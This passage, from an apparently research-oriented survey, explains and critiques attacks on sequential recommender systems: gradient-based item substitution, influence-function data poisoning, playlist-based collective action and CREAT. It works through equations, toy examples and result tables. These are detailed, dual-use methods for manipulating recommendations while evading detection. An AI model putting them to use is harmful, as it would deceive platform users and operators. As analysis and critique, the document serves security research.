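The main attack in the 2021 work uses this gradient to choose items to append to the end of a user's history. The attacker first appends the target as a placeholder, assuming that the best item to add lies close to it in the embedding space, and computes the gradient there. The attacker then moves the placeholder's embedding a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss and finds the ten real items closest to the result by cosine similarity. The attacker tries each of the ten in the model, keeps the one that gives the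 target the highest score, and repeats the process for the next item. The target can appear among the added items, but never twice in a row.

Du and colleagues use "SimAlter" for the similarity baseline, but Su and colleagues use it for the gradient-based append attack. A weak SimAlter result therefore counts against using gradients only if it comes from Su and colleagues' paper.

### The substitution attack

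Yue and colleagues adapted the gradient method to replace existing items anywhere in the history, an attack that later papers call Replace. It first computes the gradient $g_i$ for every position and ranks the positions by gradient length, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$. Positions with long gradients are vulnerable because a small change there should have a large effect. In the toy example, the gradient length is 0.57 for the mug and 0.19 for each of the other two items, so the attack picks the mug.

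Next comes the sign step, which image-recognition attacks also use:

$$\tilde e_i = e(x_i) - \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

Every entry of the embedding moves by exactly 1, up or down, whichever should lower the loss. The mug goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (−0.2, 1.2). With an image, the attacker could stop there, since small changes to pixel values still give a valid image. A history can contain only real products, and the shop sells nothing at (−0.2, 1.2). The attack therefore projects the result back to the catalogue by choosing the real item $c$ whose embedding points most nearly the same way:

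$$x_i' = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\tilde e_i,\ e(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos\big(e(x_i),\ e(c)\big) \ge 0.5$$

The face cream is the closest match, at 0.99, but it is too unlike the mug to meet the condition on the right, so the soap set, at 0.83, takes its place.

That condition is one of two limits meant to keep the attack stealthy. The other is a maximum of two substitutions per history on ML-1M and one on every other dataset. Yue and colleagues note that an attacker can also use the same method to inject an item, by inserting one and then attacking its position.

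For an untargeted attack, the attacker reverses the gradient so that the step makes the model's top recommendation less likely. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user would have chosen next.

A minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional embedding space are usually close to perpendicular, so this limit mostly admits items that training has placed near each other. Some items have no neighbour above 0.5, and the defence that Yue and colleagues propose alongside the attack allows for this. Two products can also have similar embeddings because they play similar roles in people's histories, even if a person would find one a strange substitute for the other.

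The algorithm as printed can also fail to enforce the limit. It sets the score of every forbidden item to zero and then picks the item with the highest score. If all the permitted items point away from the shifted embedding, their scores are negative, so the algorithm picks a forbidden item. This is most likely for items with few neighbours.

### How far the target moves

Yue and colleagues tested the attack on four models (NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker) with five datasets (Beauty, ML-1M, ML-20M, Steam and LastFM). For the targeted attack, they chose 15 target items of varying popularity, altered the histories used to evaluate the models, and averaged the results.

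The largest targeted effect was on NARM with ML-1M. Two substitutions per history raised the target's NDCG@10 from 0.074 to 0.285 and its hit rate from 0.150 to 0.436. In the untargeted version, the model's NDCG@10 for the user's true next film fell from 0.624 to 0.154, and the film appeared in the top ten 33% of the time, down from 82% before the attack.

The table shows averages over the four models. It lists the datasets in order of density, which is the share of all possible user-item pairs that appear in the data.

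| Dataset | Density | Substitutions allowed | Target's NDCG@10, before and after | Ordinary NDCG@10, before and after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 16.9% | 1 | 0.103, 0.175 | 0.666, 0.602 |
| ML-1M | 4.8% | 2 | 0.076, 0.250 | 0.579, 0.154 |
| ML-20M | 0.8% | 1 | 0.092, 0.125 | 0.763, 0.640 |
| Steam | 0.1% | 1 | 0.091, 0.159 | 0.605, 0.414 |
| Beauty | 0.1% | 1 | 0.068, 0.179 | 0.342, 0.214 |

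These figures are higher than they would be on a real site, because the target is ranked against only 100 randomly drawn items. An item in tenth place has nine of those 100 above it, which suggests that about 9% of the full catalogue, or roughly 300 films on ML-1M, would also rank above it. Even second place in the sample corresponds to about 35th place in the full catalogue. A hit rate of 0.436 therefore shows that the attack moved the target well up the ranking for many users, but not that 44% of them would see it among ten recommendations from the full catalogue.

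The gradient's contribution also varies. On NARM with ML-1M, SimAlter reached only 0.084, against 0.285 for the substitution attack. The two were almost level on SASRec with Beauty (0.184 and 0.187) and Locker with Beauty (0.133 and 0.134), and SimAlter was slightly ahead on Locker with Steam. In these last three cases, the attacker would have done about as well by inserting an item that resembles the target.

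A larger budget makes the attack much stronger. In the 2021 experiments, appending ten items to each ML-1M history raised the NDCG@10 of moderately popular targets on NARM from 0.037 to 0.902. With two substitutions, Yue and colleagues raised NDCG@10 for the middle third of targets by an average of only 0.057. The two groups of targets aren't identical, and the appended items could include the target itself, but the gap is far too large for the choice of targets to explain.

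### Why popular targets gain most

Popular items benefited most from the substitution attack on every dataset. Yue and colleagues split the targets into thirds by popularity and report these average gains in NDCG@10:

| Dataset | Most popular third | Middle third | Least popular third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 0.409 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Beauty | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Steam | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
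| LastFM | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| ML-20M | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

On ML-1M, popular targets accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total gain, so the main result for that dataset mostly reflects films that many people had already watched.

Yue and colleagues suggest that popular items have more neighbours in the embedding space, which gives the attacker more possible substitutes. The metric, NDCG@10, probably also contributes to the pattern because it counts only items that reach the top ten. A popular item starts close enough to the top ten that a modest rise in its score moves it in for many users. Gains in NDCG@10 are also absolute, so an obscure film that starts near zero and gains 0.057 may have multiplied its exposure several times, even though the popular film gained seven times as much.

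Du and colleagues had less success promoting unpopular items. In their tests, which retrain the model, Replace raised the least popular fifth of items only from 0.005 to 0.006 on NARM with ML-1M. They suggest that few real items in the catalogue are close to an unpopular target, so the projection ends up far from where the gradient pointed. Su and colleagues also found almost no effect on unpopular targets after retraining.

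The first of these results is hard to rely on. Du and colleagues list 27 clean figures by popularity group for NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on ML-1M, Steam and Beauty, and 26 of them match the 2021 paper's to the third decimal. The matches include figures for Beauty, even though the two papers used different versions of that dataset. Du and colleagues almost certainly carried the clean figures over from the 2021 paper, so the figures are a poor baseline for attacks on a different dataset and possibly on different targets.

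The gradient-based append attack can promote obscure items if the budget is large enough, but one or two changes may not be enough. With ten additions per history on ML-1M, the least popular fifth of targets rose from 0.005 to 0.701 on NARM. With two additions on Steam, the least popular fifth rose to 0.160 on SASRec but reached only 0.017 on NARM and stayed at zero on BERT4Rec.

### Which models and datasets are easiest to move

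NARM was the most vulnerable model in the targeted substitution tests. Averaged over the five datasets, the target's NDCG@10 rose by about 176% on NARM, 106% on SASRec, 102% on BERT4Rec and 82% on Locker. Yue and colleagues attribute NARM's weakness to its reliance on local patterns in time, while attention lets the other three use the user's whole history. They add that BERT4Rec and Locker may also benefit from training on blanked-out items, which forces them to use the wider context.

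The untargeted results support this explanation less strongly. Accuracy fell by 34% on NARM, 33% on BERT4Rec, 32% on SASRec and 27% on Locker. Only Locker's drop was noticeably smaller, and Locker differs from BERT4Rec mainly in giving more attention to nearby items. If local patterns were the problem, its accuracy should have fallen more than BERT4Rec's.

The append attack affects SASRec more than NARM, the reverse of their order under the other attack. On Steam and Beauty, it raised the target's NDCG@10 from 0.071 to 0.571 on SASRec but only from 0.068 to 0.286 on NARM. One likely reason is that SASRec predicts from the last position in the history, where the appended items go. A platform that chose either model for its resistance to one attack could therefore be more exposed to the other.

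Yue and colleagues also conclude that dense datasets are generally more robust, comparing LastFM, where untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by 9.5%, with Beauty, where the reduction was 37.5%. ML-1M is an exception, since it is the second-densest dataset but had the largest reduction, 73%. Accuracy fell by only 16% on ML-20M, the other film dataset, which is much sparser.

ML-1M is the only dataset on which the attacker could make two substitutions, and this may account for some of the difference. The two film datasets also differ in catalogue size, and the models read up to 200 items of each history on ML-1M but 50 on ML-20M. For Beauty and Steam, short histories explain the results at least as well as low density does. One substitution changes a ninth of an average Beauty history, but only a fiftieth of what the model reads from a long LastFM history. To isolate the effect of density, someone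 would have to make a single dataset sparser and repeat the attack with the same number of substitutions and the same history length.

### Why one gradient step is a rough guide

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in an embedding, but substituting an item changes the embedding a lot. The approximation still works well in the toy example, where the gradient predicts that the soap set will reduce the loss from 1.12 to 0.67 and the actual result is 0.72. But the toy example keeps the attention weights constant. In a real model the weights depend on the items, so the new item may get less attention than the old one. If the swap changed the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the face cream's probability would be 0.35, barely higher than before the swap.

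The sign step loses more information because it moves an entry by 1 whether that entry strongly affects the loss or barely affects it. If the original embedding's entries are typically much smaller than 1, the step is also much larger than the embedding, so the search looks for much the same items whichever item was there before.

Projection adds another error because the nearest permitted item may be far from the point the sign step reached. The append attack partly corrects for this by testing ten real items in the model. The substitution attack takes the closest match without testing it, and on ML-1M it chooses both substitutions from a single gradient, although the first swap may change which second swap is best. It also chooses the position with the longest gradient, which may have no useful substitute within the similarity limit. In the toy example, the game and the headset tie for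 second place, but only the headset is similar enough to the soap set to be replaced by it.

Du and colleagues argue that finding the best item normally takes several gradient steps, and Su and colleagues also attribute the weakness of single-step attacks to taking only one. Both papers report stronger attacks, but these use quite different methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from extra steps alone.

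Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that items that suit the gradient may make no sense to a person. Their example is an attack that adds a smart speaker to a history to promote running headphones. They combine the gradient with a measure of how often each item occurs alongside the target in real histories, then test the best candidates on the copied model. On BERT4Rec with ML-1M, this change alone raised the attack's success rate only from 0.817 to 0.819. If it helps the attacker, it does so by making the additions look more natural.

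These approximations suggest that the published results understate what a well-informed attacker could do with the same budget. An average Beauty history has nine items and the catalogue has 12,101, so there are about 109,000 possible single swaps. An attacker with a good copy of the model could try them all for a particular victim, and the similarity limit would leave far fewer to try.

### Who the attack reaches

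A swap affects only the user whose history contains it. The figures above are averages over altered histories, so they overstate the effect on a platform where the attacker reaches only some users. For NARM on ML-1M, the hit rate rose from 0.150 to 0.436. If the attacker could alter only one history in ten, the hit rate across all users would rise to about 0.179.

The attacker's work also grows with the number of users targeted. On the same figures, the attacker gains one extra hit for every three or four altered histories, even with the easier ranking against 100 items. The attacker has to compute a separate swap for each user, because the gradient depends on the rest of that user's history.

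The effect may not last either. Suppose the shopper in the toy example buys another game after the attacker has swapped the mug for the soap set. If the encoder applies the same weights to the latest three items, the new game gets the weight of 0.6 and the soap set drops to 0.2. The face cream's probability then falls from 0.49 to 0.34, almost the same as before the swap.

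## How can altered histories change what the model learns for everyone?

Swapping items in one shopper's history changes what that shopper sees, and a few later purchases may undo the effect. Altered training data can affect everyone, but to choose which histories to alter, the attacker must predict what the platform's model will learn from them.

### Why the attacker can't try every change

ML-1M has 6,040 users and 3,416 films, so there are about 20.6 million ways to add one film to one user's history. Testing each one exactly would take a full training run. In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) report an average of 1.5 hours per run on a single graphics card across ML-1M and three smaller datasets. At that speed, 20.6 million runs would take about 3,500 years on one card.

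Those runs would cover only one change at a time. If every user gets one extra film, there are 3,416 to the power of 6,040 possible combinations.

### Estimating the effect of one altered history

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's parameters would shift if the training data changed slightly. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from robust statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. LOKI and INFAttack, the attack by Du and colleagues, both use influence functions.

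Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the clean training histories and $L$ the training loss, so that the clean parameters are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} L(x_v;\theta)$$

The attacker wants to know what happens if $x'_u$ replaces user $u$'s history $x_u$. Instead of making the swap all at once, give the altered history a small weight $\varepsilon$ and take the same weight away from the original:

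$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} L(x_v;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\big[L(x'_u;\theta) - L(x_u;\theta)\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the clean model. With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the original history cancels out and the altered one takes its place. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} \nabla L(x_v;\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\big[\nabla L(x'_u;\hat\theta_\varepsilon) - \nabla L(x_u;\hat\theta_\varepsilon)\big] = 0$$

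Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(x'_u;\hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_u;\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x'_u;\hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_u;\hat\theta)\big]$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The bracket is the extra pull that the altered history exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.

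The attacker cares about the target item, not the parameters themselves. Let $L_{\text{atk}}$ be the sum over users of $-\log P(\text{target})$, which is low when the model is likely to recommend the target. By the chain rule, the influence of the swap is

$$I = \frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L_{\text{atk}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x'_u;\hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_u;\hat\theta)\big]$$

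and the estimated change in $L_{\text{atk}}$ from the full swap is $I/n$. A negative value is good for the attacker.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, the strength of the link between consoles and face cream (the numbers here are invented). Each of ten histories has a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that best fits that history. If $a$ is 0.2 for all ten, then $\hat\theta$ is 0.2 and $H$ is 1. The attacker alters one history so that its $a$ becomes 1.2. Its gradient changes from 0 to −1, so by the formula $\hat\theta$ should rise by 1/10 to 0.3, the same value that retraining would give.

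This example assumes that the model recommends face cream with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and that one such user represents them all. When the attacker alters one history, the predicted change in the attack loss is −0.045, and the true change is −0.044. When the attacker alters all ten histories in this way, the predictions add up to −0.450, which overstates the true change of −0.335 by about a third.

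### Making the formula computable

A real recommender's Hessian often has no inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains why this happens in large networks generally. The parameters can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero or almost zero. Du and colleagues therefore add a damping term $\lambda$ to the diagonal and invert $H + \lambda I$ instead. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the inverse would multiply the pull by 10,000 without damping, but by only 99 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Where the curvature is 1, the same damping has little effect.

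Damping has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their clean values, so too much damping distorts the estimate. Du and colleagues tried six values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and 0.005 or 0.01 usually worked best.

The Hessian is also far too big to write down. If each film on ML-1M has an embedding of 50 numbers, the embeddings alone have about 171,000 parameters, and their Hessian has 29 billion entries. However, the attacker needs only the inverse multiplied by a vector $b$, and a series can approximate that. With $\tilde H = H + \lambda I$, start from $r_0 = b$ and repeat

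$$r_j = b + (I - \tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. With a single curvature of 0.5 and $b = 1$, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. The series converges only if every curvature lies between 0 and 2, so the loss may need rescaling first. At each step, the attack samples one user and uses that user's Hessian in place of the average over everyone. This makes each step cheap but noisy, so the attacker averages several runs.

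An attacker can do this once for the target, with $b = \nabla L_{\text{atk}}$, and reuse the result. Each candidate history then takes one gradient and one multiplication instead of 1.5 hours of training. One round still requires 20.6 million gradients on ML-1M and about 4 billion on Steam. Du and colleagues give no running times and list faster estimation as future work. Su and colleagues criticise INFAttack for its complexity and for losing accuracy on deeper models, but didn't include it in their experiments.

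### How INFAttack builds a polluted history

INFAttack first trains the recommender on the clean data. For each user, it then makes one copy of the user's history for every item in the catalogue and appends that item to the copy. It computes the influence of each copy, keeps the one with the largest absolute influence, and repeats this until it has added the allowed number of items.

The search is greedy in that it never reconsiders an item it has added, and it scores each user's candidates as if everyone else's history were still clean. But INFAttack ends up altering every history, and in that case the toy estimate was a third too large. The attacker can tolerate some error in the estimates because it only needs to rank the candidates correctly.

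Using the absolute value is a more serious problem. Suppose adding a soap set to a shopper's history has an influence of −0.8 and adding another game has an influence of +0.9. The soap set would promote the face cream and the game would make it less likely to be recommended, but the printed rule picks the game because its absolute value is larger.

The stopping rule is also wrong. It ends the search when the highest influence is below zero, which is when every candidate would help the attacker. Du and colleagues describe a higher influence as better for the target, but they define influence as the derivative of a loss that is lower when the target does well. Reversing the sign would fix the stopping rule, but choosing items by absolute value could still select one that hurts the attack. The attack's large reported gains suggest that the code differs from the printed algorithm, or that such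 items rarely have the largest absolute influence.

### What INFAttack achieved

Du and colleagues tested the attack on four models and five datasets, with 15 randomly chosen target items. The table gives the target's NDCG@10 before and after the attack.

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec | Locker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 0.064, 0.274 | 0.065, 0.302 | 0.057, 0.240 | 0.073, 0.258 |
| Steam | 0.070, 0.272 | 0.073, 0.217 | 0.068, 0.254 | 0.097, 0.138 |
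| Beauty | 0.066, 0.256 | 0.069, 0.320 | 0.064, 0.182 | 0.065, 0.138 |
| LastFM | 0.099, 0.273 | 0.152, 0.213 | 0.086, 0.125 | 0.104, 0.129 |
| ML-20M | 0.093, 0.168 | 0.135, 0.146 | 0.106, 0.125 | 0.084, 0.115 |

On SASRec with ML-1M, the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target item rose from 13.5% to 48.7%. The gains on ML-20M were much smaller.

Choosing the items carefully seems to matter. When Du and colleagues appended random items instead, the SASRec figure for ML-1M was 13.7%, almost the same as for the clean model. NARM and BERT4Rec followed the same pattern. The Locker results in this test are unusable because, on three datasets, they repeat the BERT4Rec figures and contradict the main results. The comparison with random items is the best evidence that the influence estimates are useful, but it is indirect, because Du and colleagues don't check any of the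 estimates against a retrained model.

Such a check would be worthwhile because influence functions have a mixed record. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, they can be very accurate for simple models and some shallow networks, but a network's depth, width and starting values can all reduce their accuracy. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) attributes the problem partly to high curvature in very deep networks, which makes a linear estimate inaccurate, and partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) partly defends the method by arguing that the usual test, which removes an example and retrains an already trained network, is invalid for most deep-learning applications. Typical sequential recommenders are fairly shallow by current standards, which should make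 the estimates more accurate.

Nearly all the benefit went to items that were already reasonably popular. For the most popular fifth of targets on SASRec with Beauty, NDCG@10 rose from 0.246 to 0.998, which puts the target first for practically every user. For the least popular fifth, it rose from 0.007 to 0.011. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the gain for the least popular items was 0.005 or less in 19 cases, including six with no gain. Du and colleagues nonetheless describe the attack as consistently effective for popular and unpopular items.

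The one exception, a reported rise from 0.008 to 0.121 for the least popular items on SASRec with ML-1M, is probably a typing error. For NARM and BERT4Rec on the same dataset, the average of the three popularity groups, weighted by size (20%, 60% and 20%), matches the overall result to the third decimal. For SASRec, the average matches only if the figure is 0.012 instead of 0.121.

### A small change per user, a large change in total

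INFAttack adds one or two items to each user's history. This totals 22,363 added interactions on Beauty, where the average product has about 17, and 334,289 on Steam, or nearly 8% of the data.

With so many additions, simply appending the target to every history might also work well, because the model would learn directly that the target comes next. INFAttack's candidates include the target, and Du and colleagues don't report which items the attack chose, so it may often have done this. Their simplest baseline, RandomAlter, inserts the target along with random items, but it barely promotes the target. On NARM with ML-20M, the target's hit rate went from 0.157 to 0.161.

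A similar attack by Su and colleagues had a much larger effect. They changed at most two items in 10% of the histories, using the target and random filler items, and then retrained NARM on ML-20M. The target's hit rate rose from 0.0215 to 0.2080. Du and colleagues altered far more histories with almost no effect, and a likely explanation is that they didn't retrain the model for this baseline. The two papers also choose targets differently and may rank them against different numbers of items, but these differences are unlikely to explain such different results.

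Their figures for the stronger baselines support the same conclusion. For Locker, they match the fixed-model results of Yue and colleagues on every dataset. For NARM and SASRec, the figures for SimAlter and for Replace, the substitution attack, match to the third decimal on LastFM and ML-20M. The BERT4Rec figures for these attacks match too, except that the LastFM figures appear under ML-20M and the ML-20M figures under LastFM.

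Some clean figures also look like copying errors. For SASRec on LastFM, the clean NDCG@10 is given as 0.152, but Yue and colleagues report 0.152 as Recall@10 and 0.103 as NDCG@10. SimAlter's NDCG@10 is 0.145, so it appears to harm the target when compared with 0.152 but to help it when compared with 0.103.

In 11 of the 20 combinations, then, the comparison is almost certainly between a retrained model and a fixed one. There, INFAttack's average lead over Replace is only 0.012. In the other nine (NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on ML-1M, Steam and Beauty), it is 0.086. These nine may be fair comparisons, but some of their figures are odd. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, the Recall@10 figures for both SimAlter and Replace equal those of Yue and colleagues, and the NDCG@10 figures are exactly 0.010 lower.

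On ML-1M, Yue and colleagues' own results for Replace, which involved no retraining, are slightly better than INFAttack's on NARM (0.285 against 0.274) and BERT4Rec (0.245 against 0.240). Du and colleagues also overstate the average lead. They report 0.131 for NARM, 0.133 for SASRec and 0.126 for BERT4Rec, but these are the largest leads on any one dataset. The averages are 0.054, 0.057 and 0.060.

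INFAttack's gains over the clean model on ML-1M, Steam and Beauty are too large for these problems alone to explain. It is unclear whether INFAttack is a stronger attack than Replace.

### Does the effect reach people whose histories are untouched?

Su and colleagues' simple attack on ML-20M changed the histories of only 10% of users, but raised the target's hit rate across all users to 0.208. If the attack had affected only those users, the rate could have reached about 0.12 at most, even if every one of them had seen the target. Many users with clean histories must therefore have seen it too. INFAttack's results can't show whether this happens, because it alters everyone's history.

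Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, measured this spread directly. They studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. The fans alter their own playlists, but the effect on training is the same as if an attacker had made the changes. They insert the new song at a chosen position and keep the other songs in order, although the paper's subtitle mentions reordering playlists.

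The experiment used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, trained on a public dataset of a million Spotify playlists averaging 66 songs each. Between 10 and 20,000 playlists included the new song. The researchers retrained the model for each experiment, which took about six hours each time, then counted how often it recommended the song for 10,000 other playlists.

The effect depended mostly on the song's position in each playlist. Putting it at the same place near the start of every playlist achieved almost nothing. Putting it straight after the rarest song in each playlist worked better. Nearly half of the songs in the dataset appear only once, so the model has little other evidence about what should follow them and can learn the link from a single example.

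| Playlists altered | Other playlists that get the song, placed after the rarest song | Same, placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report these results as amplification, the share of other playlists that get the song divided by the share of playlists altered. With 200 altered playlists, amplification was about 23. For larger groups, a different method worked better. Fans put the new song just before a very popular one, so that the model learned the same association from many playlists. With 20,000 altered playlists, this method's amplification was about 10, so roughly a fifth of other playlists got the song.

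In absolute terms, 0.46% is about as small as INFAttack's gains for unpopular items, and it was probably measured on a longer recommendation list, since some of Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's further analyses use the top 50. But it required adding one song to one playlist out of 5,000, whereas INFAttack added items to every history. The target song was also new to the model, and such items are the hardest to promote.

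The fans need to know which songs are rare, but they don't need access to the model. Public information is a reasonable substitute for the training data. Using Spotify stream counts from 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification it had with full information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 0.1% kept about half.

More training also made the model easier to steer, because no one can exploit a model until it has learned the order of songs well. With 1,000 altered playlists, amplification was 0.02 after one pass through the data, 8 after two and 26 after twelve, though results varied a lot between runs.

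The method may work less well on a dataset like ML-1M, where the average film has nearly 300 ratings and few contexts are rare. A shop with a large catalogue and many products that hardly anyone buys would be more vulnerable.

### Small changes that nobody aimed

Even a change with no target can affect every user's recommendations. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) deleted one random interaction from the training data, retrained the model and compared the new recommendations with the old ones. It tested four models on four datasets of 134,000 to 1.3 million interactions. It measured similarity by rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0.5 for two random ones.

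On Foursquare, a dataset of visits to places, deleting one interaction out of 192,602 lowered the overlap to between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model, but hardly changed accuracy. Oh and colleagues explain that the deletion slightly alters one update during training, which then alters the updates that follow. Training also rewards the model for ranking the true next item highly but does little to constrain the order of the rest. *FINEST* (2024) similarly notes that earlier methods for stabilising recommenders typically protect the rank of only one item.

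Oh and colleagues then looked for the most disruptive interaction to change. Their method, CASPER, links each interaction to the same user's next one and to the next one involving the same item, then picks the interaction that leads to the most others through these links. On LatentCross, a recurrent model, deleting that interaction lowered the overlap to 0.67, and replacing its item with an unpopular one lowered it to 0.52, about the level of a random ranking. On TiSASRec, a relative of SASRec, deleting the interaction CASPER picked gave an overlap of 0.85, barely lower than the overlap after deleting some user's latest interaction.

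These results show that training is unstable, but not that an attacker can control the outcome. Betello and colleagues trained SASRec twice on the same ML-1M data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values. On average, the two versions' top-20 lists shared only about 14 or 15 items. Oh and colleagues kept the seed fixed, so the deletion caused the changes they saw, but a new seed might have changed the lists just as much. To promote a particular item, an attacker has to move it up many users' lists, as happened in the playlist experiment.

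Betello and colleagues also removed ten items from every training history, which on ML-1M is about 6% of the data. SASRec's accuracy, measured by NDCG@20, fell by 0.07% when the items came from the beginning of each history, 0.7% when they came from the middle and 56% when they came from the end. When GRU4Rec, a recurrent model, was trained on visits to places in New York, the largest drop was 7%, again from removing items at the end.

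Oh and colleagues found the opposite for single changes. Deleting a user's first interaction disrupted LatentCross's rankings more than deleting the last one. But the two studies measure different things, and an early change can reshuffle the lists without affecting accuracy. LatentCross processes the data in chronological order, which gives an early change more time to spread through training. The latest items matter more for what the model learns to predict next, which suits an attack like INFAttack that adds items at the end.

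## How does an attack trade strength against distribution shift?

To stay inconspicuous, Replace and INFAttack set fixed limits on what they change. CREAT, the attack by Su and colleagues, instead measures how far each altered history has shifted from the original and weighs that shift against the attack's strength.

### Why target patterns instead of whole histories?

Su and colleagues argue that earlier attacks evaluate each change by its effect on the history as a whole. To promote face cream, such an attack makes a shopper's overall tastes look more like those of someone who buys cosmetics. This works mainly on users who already have similar interests, and it shifts the history noticeably. Each altered history also has little effect, so the attacker has to alter many, which raises the risk of detection.

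CREAT targets patterns, which are short runs of items such as a console followed by a controller. If the model learns to associate face cream with that pair, it may recommend the cream to anyone whose history contains a similar pair, whatever else they buy. The playlist experiment supports part of this reasoning, since fans got a new song recommended to other listeners by placing it right after a rare one.

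The contrast with earlier attacks is less clear than Su and colleagues suggest. Replace, an earlier attack, also changes single items, at the positions where the model is most sensitive. Su and colleagues claim that the earlier attacks cause larger shifts, but they never test this directly by applying their own measure of shift to those attacks.

### Choosing where to put the target

CREAT replaces items only with the target item, so the attack consists of choosing which positions to overwrite. A small model called a masker reads a history and picks a position, CREAT puts the target there, and the masker picks again if the budget allows. With two replacements in an average ML-1M history, there are about 13,000 possible pairs of positions. On Beauty, the attacker gets one replacement and has about seven positions to choose from, because an average history has nine items and the experiment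 reserves the last two for validation and testing.

Two rewards guide the choice. The directionality reward favours places where the target doesn't fit. For each inserted target, it adds the distance from the target to everything before it and the distance to everything after it:

$$R_{\text{dir}} = \sum_j \Big[ D\big(\varphi(\text{before}_j),\, \varphi(t)\big) + D\big(\varphi(t),\, \varphi(\text{after}_j)\big) \Big]$$

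Here $\varphi$ is the recommender's own encoder, $t$ is the target and $D$ is Euclidean distance. Placing the target between unrelated items is meant to create new links from those items to the target.

The diversity reward favours positions that split the history into dissimilar pieces, so that the target becomes linked to several kinds of behaviour. CREAT scales each piece's vector to length 1 and puts the cosine similarity of every pair into a table called a Gram matrix. The reward is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. For two pieces with similarity $c$,

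$$R_{\text{div}} = \log\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = \log(1-c^2)$$

This is 0, its maximum, when the two vectors are at right angles, and it falls towards minus infinity as they become identical.

Suppose the earlier shopper, who bought the game (1, 0), the headset (0.9, 0.1) and the games-themed mug (0.8, 0.2), then buys a lipstick (0.2, 0.8). This time the encoder takes plain averages. The target is still the face cream at (0, 1).

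| Item replaced | Average before | Average after | Directionality | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.12 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| Mug | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.63 | −0.09 | 1.54 |

An attack that considered only directionality would replace the headset with the cream, which puts the cream deep among the gaming products. Adding diversity to the total changes the choice to the mug in this example, because replacing the mug puts the cream between the gaming products and the cosmetics.

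Neither INFAttack's reward nor CREAT's includes the target's exposure. INFAttack estimates how a change would affect the target's score after retraining. CREAT rewards placing the target among unfamiliar and varied items, on the assumption that this will promote it. CREAT's reward takes much less computation, but only retraining the model can show whether the approach works.

The directionality reward also works directly against stealth. Replace's similarity limit rules out swapping the mug for the face cream, but CREAT has no such limit, and its reward favors this kind of mismatch. When CREAT beats Replace, part of its advantage may come from changes that Replace does not allow.

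### Shift as the cost of moving mass

To restrain the masker, CREAT uses optimal transport to measure how much a history has changed. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the original problem, posed by the mathematician Gaspard Monge, as moving a pile of sand into a pit of a different shape with the least work. Two histories can take the place of the pile and the pit, with each purchase as a share of the sand. The less work it takes to turn one history into the other, the smaller the shift.

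Suppose each purchase in a history of ten holds a tenth of the mass, and an attack replaces one of them. If the mass on the other nine doesn't move, the remaining tenth must move to the new item. At a transport cost of $C$ per unit of mass, the total is $0.1\,C$, which grows without limit as the new item becomes less like the one it replaces.

Unbalanced optimal transport relaxes the requirement to move everything. Some mass can disappear from the old item and appear at the new one, for a penalty. Let $a$ be the mass at stake, $m$ the amount that actually moves, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty at each end. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the cost is

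$$\min_m\ mC + 2\lambda\Big(m\log\frac{m}{a} - m + a\Big) = 2\lambda a\,\big(1 - e^{-C/2\lambda}\big)$$

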